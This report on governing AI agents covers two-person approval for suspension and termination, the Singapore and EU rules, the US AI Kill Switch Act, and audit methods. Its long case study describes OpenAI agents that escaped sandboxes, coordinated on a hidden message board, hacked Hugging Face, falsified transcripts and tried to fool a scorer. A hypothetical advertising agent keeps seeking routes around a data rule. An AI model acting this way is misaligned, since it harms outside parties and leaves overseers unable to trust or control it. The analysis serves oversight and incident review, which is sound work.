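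### What Singapore's framework and the bank templates require

Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it in January and called for significant checkpoints at which a human must approve an agent's work. IMDA's May 2026 revision recommends checkpoints before an agent takes an action that is high-stakes, irreversible (such as making a payment or deleting data) or unusual (such as opening a database outside its job). Users can add their own checkpoints, for example for purchases above a certain amount.

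IMDA suggests that organisations can require approvers to write down a reason before approving or rejecting a high-risk action. It also suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposed actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean they are approving requests unread. The retailer could apply both ideas to terminations. If the compliance officer has co-signed 40 in a row, each within a minute, the second signature probably isn't preventing many mistakes.

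IMDA treats suspension and termination differently, but doesn't discuss signatures for either. A high-priority alert may require the organisation to halt the agent until a human reviews the case. After a catastrophic malfunction, the organisation should consider termination and a fallback, but the passage doesn't name anyone who must approve the termination. Elsewhere, IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable. If the retailer applies the same default to its own decisions, a suspended agent stays suspended whenever a signer is unreachable.

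The bank templates require two approvals to keep an agent running, rather than to terminate it. They classify agents by risk, and every high-risk agent must have a sponsor, a named person who is responsible for it. In *Control 2.26*, the agent's access expires after 12 months unless both the head of AI governance and the compliance officer renew it. *Sponsorship Lifecycle Workflows* adds a monthly check in which the sponsor and the compliance department must each confirm that the business still needs the agent. If either confirmation is missing, the system suspends the agent and alerts the security team.

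This arrangement fits the argument for asymmetry well, because the agent stops by default and needs two people to continue. For permanent removal, however, *Control 2.26* only has the sponsor start the process and an administrator carry it out, and doesn't mention a second approval. A sponsor who caused a violation could therefore start the removal of the agent involved, although the template requires firms to keep the logs.

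The templates also conflict over what happens when a sponsor leaves the company. The instructions in *Control 2.26* tell firms not to disable the agent by default, because Microsoft's software automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. But the control's table of requirements, like *Sponsorship Lifecycle Workflows*, tells firms to suspend a high-risk agent immediately. A firm that adopts the templates must choose one of these rules before it configures the software.

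There is no known public account of a company that requires two signatures to terminate an AI agent, so co-signed termination is still a proposal. Two-person approval is an established practice for some other decisions. The bank templates recommend it for renewing an agent's access, but they don't show that any bank does this.

### How often two signers are available

Suppose each signer can be reached 95% of the time, and one person's absence doesn't make another's more likely. If the rule names two people and requires both, the chance of reaching them is:

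0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%

If the rule names three people and any two may sign, the chance is:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993, or over 99%

The first term is the chance that all three are available, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If any one of the three can suspend the agent, the chance that someone is available to do so is 99.99%.

A 90% chance of reaching everyone who must sign is good enough for a termination, because that decision can wait until the next working day. It would be far too low for a suspension, because staff would be unable to stop the agent for one alarm in ten.

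The real figures will be lower if the signers tend to be away at the same time. Three signers at the same office party, or three who depend on the same messaging service during an outage, are no more available than one. If such events make everyone unreachable 3% of the time, adding signers at that company cannot raise availability above 97%.

Adding a third signer makes a bad approval more likely if any two signatures are enough. If each person has a 2% chance of approving a wrongful termination, independently of the others, two signers will both approve it 0.04% of the time. If three are asked, at least two will approve it about 0.12% of the time. A dishonest manager could also ask whichever colleague is less careful to co-sign.

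The retailer can keep most of the availability without allowing every possible pair of signers. It could require one signature from the marketing manager or her deputy, and one from the compliance officer or the head of security, so that one signer always comes from outside the marketing department. At least one person in each of these two groups is available 99.75% of the time, so the retailer can get both signatures about 99.5% of the time.

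### Who may reinstate an agent

A mistaken reinstatement is usually worse than a mistaken suspension, because the agent can do harm before the next alarm. One signature may therefore be too few for a reinstatement, even though the owner can reverse it by suspending the agent again.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the advertising agent's fault remains, and that the fault would cause $9,800 of harm. If a second reviewer reduces the chance to 5%, the review prevents $490 of harm on average. That justifies a one-day delay, which costs the retailer $200, but not a three-day delay, which costs $600. The second reviewer's availability therefore matters more for reinstatement than for termination.

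The number of signatures needed to restart a suspended agent can depend on the trigger. If the harness suspended the agent for reaching an ordinary spending limit during a sale, the marketing manager can approve a higher limit and restart the agent without a second signature. After a policy violation, an attempt to tamper with the monitor, or an unexplained change of strategy, a second person should have to approve the restart. Neither signer should be someone whose instruction or code may have caused the problem. The reasons for excluding agents also apply here, so a reviewing agent may recommend a restart but not approve one.

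The signers now have different interests. The business owner loses money every day the agent is idle, while security has little to gain from restarting it. If they can't agree, the agent could stay suspended indefinitely, which amounts to a termination without any signatures. The rule should set a deadline, perhaps 14 days, after which a named senior manager must decide whether to restart the agent or propose its termination. The senior manager's approval can count as one signature, but a termination still needs another.

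### Stop and suspension duties in the EU AI Act

Governments can also require an owner to stop an AI system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

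Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow its instructions. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The article doesn't require a second approval or the authority's permission for the suspension, and it doesn't say how the deployer should decide whether to resume using the system or withdraw it permanently.

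These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that advertises coffee machines wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that targets job advertisements could, because Annex III specifically lists that use.

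### The US AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress would let the government order a shutdown. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut the systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

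The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The retailer would be far below these limits, but its advertising agent would stop working if the government shut down the model behind it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

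- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment of the system's abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could go ahead over their objections, so they would not be co-signers. Requiring only consultation is reasonable for a suspension, and the bill treats even a shutdown as close to a suspension. The company would have to preserve its activity records and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it could restart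 the system if the government withdrew the order.

Most of the checks come after the stop. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and no reply counts as a refusal. A company that petitions at the last moment could therefore wait a week for an answer, so a mistaken order could be very expensive for the company and its customers. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

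The bill's definition of a covered incident is too narrow because it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would reach a case like the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is arguably too broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could include an agent that pursued an unapproved sales target, although the government's response would have to be proportionate.

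Security companies have raised practical objections. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of Check Point points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres, so somebody would have to find every copy before shutting it down. This is a serious problem for models that anyone can download, but less so for those that run only on their developers' servers. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns that a shutdown could disrupt dependent businesses overnight. The bill partly addresses this risk by requiring the Secretary to consider backup systems, earlier versions of the model and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

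Two other bills deal more directly with AI agents. ITPro reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September, would have the US standards institute NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling them. The AI INSIGHT Act covers agents on federal civilian systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the act's sponsor says it would let agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit their access, monitor them and shut them off if necessary.

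The AI Kill Switch Act has some support in both parties. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that in October the Republican Brett Guthrie joined Lieu in backing a kill-switch requirement. But on 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

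Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may improve the bill's chances of a vote, but President Trump could still veto it. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) recalls that Trump said before the elections he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, but suggests he might have to reconsider on AI because the issue has support in both parties. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and resisted anything that could hold it back.

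## What a full audit after a violation must cover

The people who decide whether to reinstate or terminate a suspended agent need a reliable account of what went wrong. Without one, they can only guess whether the fault is still there. An audit has to answer seven questions, and the owner must start keeping most of the records before anything happens:

| Question | Records that help to answer it |
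|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Harness log, logs of the outside services it used, messages to and from other agents |
| What was it authorised to do at that moment? | The authorisation in force, with the versions of the model, instructions, permissions and rules |
| When were the first breach, the first alarm and the actual stop? | Times from the harness, the monitors and outside services |
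| Who was harmed, and what did it cost? | Other companies' logs, bills, complaints, staff hours |
| Why did it happen? | The model's written reasoning, training and change records, replays |
| Did anyone miss an earlier warning? | Closed alerts and the reasons for closing them, staff messages |
| Do other agents share the fault? | The register of agents, with their models, tools and credentials |

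### The decisions before and after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents could fetch software from an internal server. They learned to use that server to reach the internet and to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work separately.

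Two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), make it possible to reconstruct the main decisions:

| Date | What staff had found | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Work continued |
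| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and a way through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed under the agents' traffic, and somebody had gained administrator access to it | Staff took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | A rebuilt server was running, with the known weaknesses blocked | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
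| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | Staff investigated and began to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

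### What the agents did

An auditor should compare the harness log with records the agent could not have changed, such as an advertising platform's list of bids. If several agents were involved, the auditor also needs their messages, because one agent's log may not show who gave it the idea for the violation.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, combined both kinds of record in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They used about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and a copy of the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks from it, directly or through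 another agent. An auditor who read only the actions in those nine transcripts could have mistaken orders for the agents' own plans.

A description of the violation should also separate how far the agent went from how much it hid. METR (2026) grades incidents on overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and on deceptiveness, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection. The retailer's advertising agent overreaches if it asks for health data after a refusal. If it also renames the column to get past the rule, it is being deceptive, and the auditor has less reason to trust anything else it reported.

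### What they were authorised to do

The auditor has to judge the agent by the authorisation in force when it acted. If the retailer labelled a column as health data on Wednesday, the agent did not break the labelling rule by using it on Tuesday. The harness should therefore record which versions of the model, instructions, permissions, rules and data labels applied to each action.

An audit must record the safeguards and filters a model ran with as well as its name, because the same name can refer to quite different systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, was also on sale to the public, but the agents in the test ran it with reduced safeguards and without the filters that block hacking.

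According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents and did not respond to a request for comment on this. Wijk and colleagues partly fill the gap by reporting that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw in its target program and warned the agent that it would fail if it used another approach.

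The agents' technical permissions allowed more than these instructions did. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the server, so the first message board did not require a break-in. The auditor should record both what the owner told the agent and what the system let it do, and report any difference as a finding.

### The first breach, the first alarm and the stop

The dates of the start, the first alarm and the shutdown depend on what the auditor counts. The agents posted their first message on 12 May and first reached the internet through the server on 26 May. The first alarm was either the internal team's observation in late May or the security alert of 27 June. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the model family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version.

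ExploitGym ended 55 days after the first internet access through the server and 23 days after the June alert. Counting from the 19 July alert gives a response time of about a day, which would make the response look much faster than it was.

The auditor should also list everything the agent did between the alert and the stop, because a faster response could have prevented those actions. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent created a new administrator account at 16:48, nearly five hours later.

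Working out the sequence of actions is difficult without exact times. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They had to reconstruct the missing times and check their method against exact times for 20 actions. A harness that records the time of every action would make this reconstruction unnecessary.

### Who was harmed and what it cost

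The owner's logs may not show who was harmed. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. OpenAI (2026) added in an update on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

An auditor should ask outside services for evidence early, because they may delete their logs within weeks. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers partly because Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials OpenAI had found, which Hugging Face had already replaced.

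The cost includes the inquiry, other people's losses and the staff time needed to respond. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. The retailer should match the size of the audit to the violation. If its agent exceeds a task limit by 30 cents, software can answer the first three questions and a manager can look at the rest in a few minutes.

### Why it happened

A violation can come from the model, its instructions, the harness, an outside attack or a person's decision, and it usually has several of these causes. In OpenAI's case, there is evidence for nearly all of them.

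OpenAI found that during one of its training runs, the model learned to cheat. Its agents probed systems outside their task more and more often because doing so sometimes earned a reward. Hard tasks made this worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agents also had large budgets and rarely gave up.

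The harness lacked safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In later tests with those instructions and that harness, the tendency to attack other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. No outsider directed the agents, but messages from other agents could have a similar effect to an attack. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another told it to do so within six minutes.

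The best way to separate such causes is to replay the case with one thing changed, as OpenAI did with its product safeguards. The result supports restoring those safeguards, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. That was sensible containment, but the auditors had only the model's records and could not test their explanations on the model itself. An owner should be able to run a suspended agent for auditors in an environment with no live credentials.

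The two inquiries also explain the attack differently. In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had got each answer. OpenAI acknowledged in August that many agents kept going for this reason, although the technical report it published the same day still describes an attempt to steal solutions.

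The difference affects the remedy. Keeping the solutions offline would not have stopped agents that already had the answers. Telling the agents how OpenAI would score them, and giving them an acceptable way to report an impossible task, might have helped more.

### What the first inquiry missed

On 5 July, OpenAI's responders treated the problem as a break-in on one server. They removed the shared credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and told the server's developer about the flaw. These repairs were reasonable, but someone also needed to check the message board to find out how so many separate agents had learned the same method.

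The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet, though it was one team that knew. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of the board and of what the agents' communication meant. An audit should therefore record who knew of each warning, whom they told and why they closed it.

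OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. A plausible explanation is that signs of hacking seem normal during a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Before blaming the staff, an auditor would want to know how many similar alerts they received that month and how many were harmless, because any warning looks obvious once its outcome is known.

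The missing information undermined the decision to restart. Rebuilding the server erased the board and closed one route, but the main model had trained while agents had both a board and internet access, so it was likely to look for them again. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but an attempt succeeded about 35 hours later.

Three failures would have been poor evidence for a restart in any case, because agents can learn from each failure and try another way.

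### Whether other agents share the fault

On 19 July, agents regained administrator access to the server with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used a different internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI had trained the two models differently in the later stages.

OpenAI stated on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement covers one target and one group of models, but an auditor needs to know whether any other agent might do the same thing. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so the fault was not confined to one company.

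The retailer should search its register for agents that share the suspended agent's model, instructions, tools or credentials. It should also copy any notes and keys in the agents' shared storage for the audit, then delete the originals.

### What the logs cannot show

Logs can contain false entries. Many of the agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent appeared to run one command while the system ran another. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they could not rule out better forgeries.

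Some transcripts also lost recent activity when the agent's virtual computer reset, and the researchers estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had regained control of the server, so the agents could have edited it first, though the researchers think this is unlikely. A harness can avoid this doubt by sending its log to a system the agent can't reach.

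The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models under investigation. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis never made clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. An auditor who uses AI to analyse transcripts should have a person and another company's model check a sample of the results.

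A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of what it considered. During the attack, one agent wrote that using a leaked credential against another company was "potentially outside intended scope", but then cited its goal as a reason to go on. The agent had therefore not simply overlooked the limit. Its written reasoning is weaker evidence of its motive, because a model can leave out what actually determined its action or write a justification for something it would have done anyway.

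The agents in this case were unusually open about their attempts to deceive the scorer. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and OpenAI tries not to train its models on that text. An agent that expects somebody to read its reasoning may write something more acceptable. An auditor should therefore test a stated motive by changing the circumstances. If agents really are attacking to fool a scorer, as they say, they should stop when they learn that no such scorer exists.

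### Comparing the two reports

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and also wrote its own report with help from outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike. The two inquiries covered different ground:

| | OpenAI's technical report | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
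| Access | OpenAI's own systems and staff | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, the message board and talks with nine researchers |
| Payment | Internal work and hired advisers | No fee, but free computing credits |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove non-public information, except the scope and terms of the inquiry |
| Main subject | The security failures, the training and the planned repairs | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation |

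OpenAI's report covers the technical faults much more fully than the decisions, which is its main weakness. It gives only one sentence to the advice of 27 June. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the report deals with technical lessons and that a separate review of its processes is continuing. Forlini also finds the report less technical than Hugging Face's own account, which included code and evidence from the company's systems. She concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI has since expanded that monitoring.

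OpenAI set the dates of the outside inquiry, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. So no independent investigator has published an assessment of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their report can't serve as a check on it.

The two reports appear to contradict each other on at least one point. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, but the outside researchers found falsified output in the transcripts they received. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do.

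METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues write that fear of discouraging future inquiries affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30, so the researchers had to paraphrase the rest.

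To OpenAI's credit, it twice invited the researchers back when they found their data incomplete. The first set contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The last set, which overlapped with the first, contained 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by a simple search for contact with the message board. The researchers significantly revised their report after each visit. If they had stopped after the first two days, their findings would have depended much more on which evidence OpenAI chose.

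### Who should audit

An internal auditor is enough for a small violation, as long as they did not build, approve or instruct the agent and do not report to anyone who did. The case for an outside auditor is stronger if the violation harmed other companies, senior managers ignored a warning or the agent tampered with its records.

An outside auditor also needs a contract that protects the audit's independence. It should let the auditor extend the period under review, add questions, choose the sample, interview the people who made the decisions and publish the conclusions. The owner can remove passwords or trade secrets before publication, but a third person should settle disputes about what to remove. Signing the contract before any incident also helps, because neither side knows then what the audit will find.

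American aviation has a stronger arrangement, in which the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates civil air accidents and can compel people to provide evidence. Airlines and manufacturers contribute expertise, but the Board decides the probable cause. A body with similar powers to investigate AI incidents would not have to worry that it might lose access to the next case after a critical report. A voluntary inquiry can start sooner, though, and Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI's researchers were forthcoming while their own investigation was still under way.

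OpenAI says outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were retained to assist its lawyers. In the United States, such work may be legally privileged, so a company may be able to keep parts of it confidential. These experts can help the owner find the facts, but outsiders need an auditor whose findings they can read.

### Legal duties on logs, evidence and reporting

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

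Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

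The provider may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Replacing a faulty agent's instructions could be such a change.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, so, like the duty to suspend, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

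California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face met that definition.

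None of these rules would normally cover the advertising agent, but ordinary law still applies. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence. If the agent had exposed the health data of customers in the EU, the retailer would generally have had 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. The retailer should therefore find out quickly whether any data left the company. EU law also discourages it from keeping personal data longer than necessary, so its logs should record that the agent requested the column "diabetes orders" without copying the orders themselves.

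### The evidence each outcome needs

Before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed a list of questions for independent inquiries into an agent's tendencies. Wijk and colleagues note that their inquiry left out three of them: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and might be corrected. These questions matter most when deciding whether to reinstate an agent, because they concern what it will do next.

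| Outcome | What the audit has to establish |
|---|---|
| Reinstatement on the old terms | The alarm was false, or the cause lay outside the agent and somebody has corrected it. The agent handles the same case properly in replays. |
| Reinstatement with tighter limits | The main causes are known. The new limits hold even if the agent tries again, including by routes it did not use before. |
| Termination | The agent is likely to repeat the violation and no affordable limit would prevent serious harm, or the cause is unknown and the possible harm is too large to risk. |

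Before a termination, the audit must also confirm that the records are safe and that other agents do not share the fault.

Replays can support the first outcome only if there are enough of them. If an agent behaves well in all of *n* independent replays, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about:

3 ÷ *n*

This is an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. After 60 clean replays it is 5%, and the retailer would need about 300 to bring it down to 1%. The formula assumes that the replays resemble live work and that the agent doesn't recognise them as tests.

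Restarting an agent under tighter limits can require less evidence about its behaviour. If the harness removes the agent's access to customer data, the retailer mainly has to test whether the removal works. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July on roughly this basis, but the new limits blocked only the routes that staff knew about. A better test would have given the same agents an impossible task in an isolated copy of the rebuilt system and let them look for other ways out.

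OpenAI's later conditions are stricter. The company now decides on each workload separately, with requirements for the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations to restart. In its technical report, OpenAI also promises to clarify who may approve a restoration.

### A one-page audit of the advertising agent

Suppose the retailer audits the suspension at 2:10 p.m., after its agent's third attempt to use health data. A compliance officer who had no part in the agent's launch could put the result on one page:

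| Question | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | It tried to build an audience of diabetes customers from a labelled column, a copied list and complaint records. The harness blocked all three attempts. | Harness log, platform's upload record |
| What was it authorised to do? | Buy search advertisements for three products, without health data. At 1:15 p.m. the marketing manager told it to find "customers with expensive health needs". | Saved authorisation, instruction history |
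| When were the breach, alarm and stop? | The first attempt and first notice came at 1:32, the suspension at 2:10 and the agent's last winning bid at 2:11. | Harness and platform times |
| Who was harmed? | No customer data left the company. The stop cost $200 in lost profit and staff time. | Upload record, sales figures, timesheets |
| Why did it happen? | The instruction conflicted with the rule, and the agent kept looking for a way round it. It did so in 41 of 60 replays with the instruction and in none of 60 without it. | Replays in a test account |
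| Did anyone miss a warning? | The harness had blocked a similar request nine days earlier. It fell outside the rule's 24-hour window, and nobody reviewed it. | Closed alerts |
| Do other agents share the fault? | The customer service agent uses the same model and can read the same complaint records. | Agent register |
| Recommended outcome | Reinstate with tighter limits. Remove the audience tool, count attempts over 30 days and have a second person check new instructions. Test the customer service agent within a week. | Test of the new limits |

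Reinstatement on the old terms would be too lenient. The manager's instruction started the episode, but in the replays the agent often looked for another route after a refusal, so a different instruction could provoke the same behaviour. Termination would be hard to justify, because the agent can do its approved work without the audience tool and a replacement built on the same model would probably behave the same way. The manager's deputy should sign instead of her.

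If the platform's record had shown that the copied list had been uploaded, the agent would have to stay suspended until the retailer had got the list deleted, found out who had used it and decided whether it must notify the customers and a regulator.
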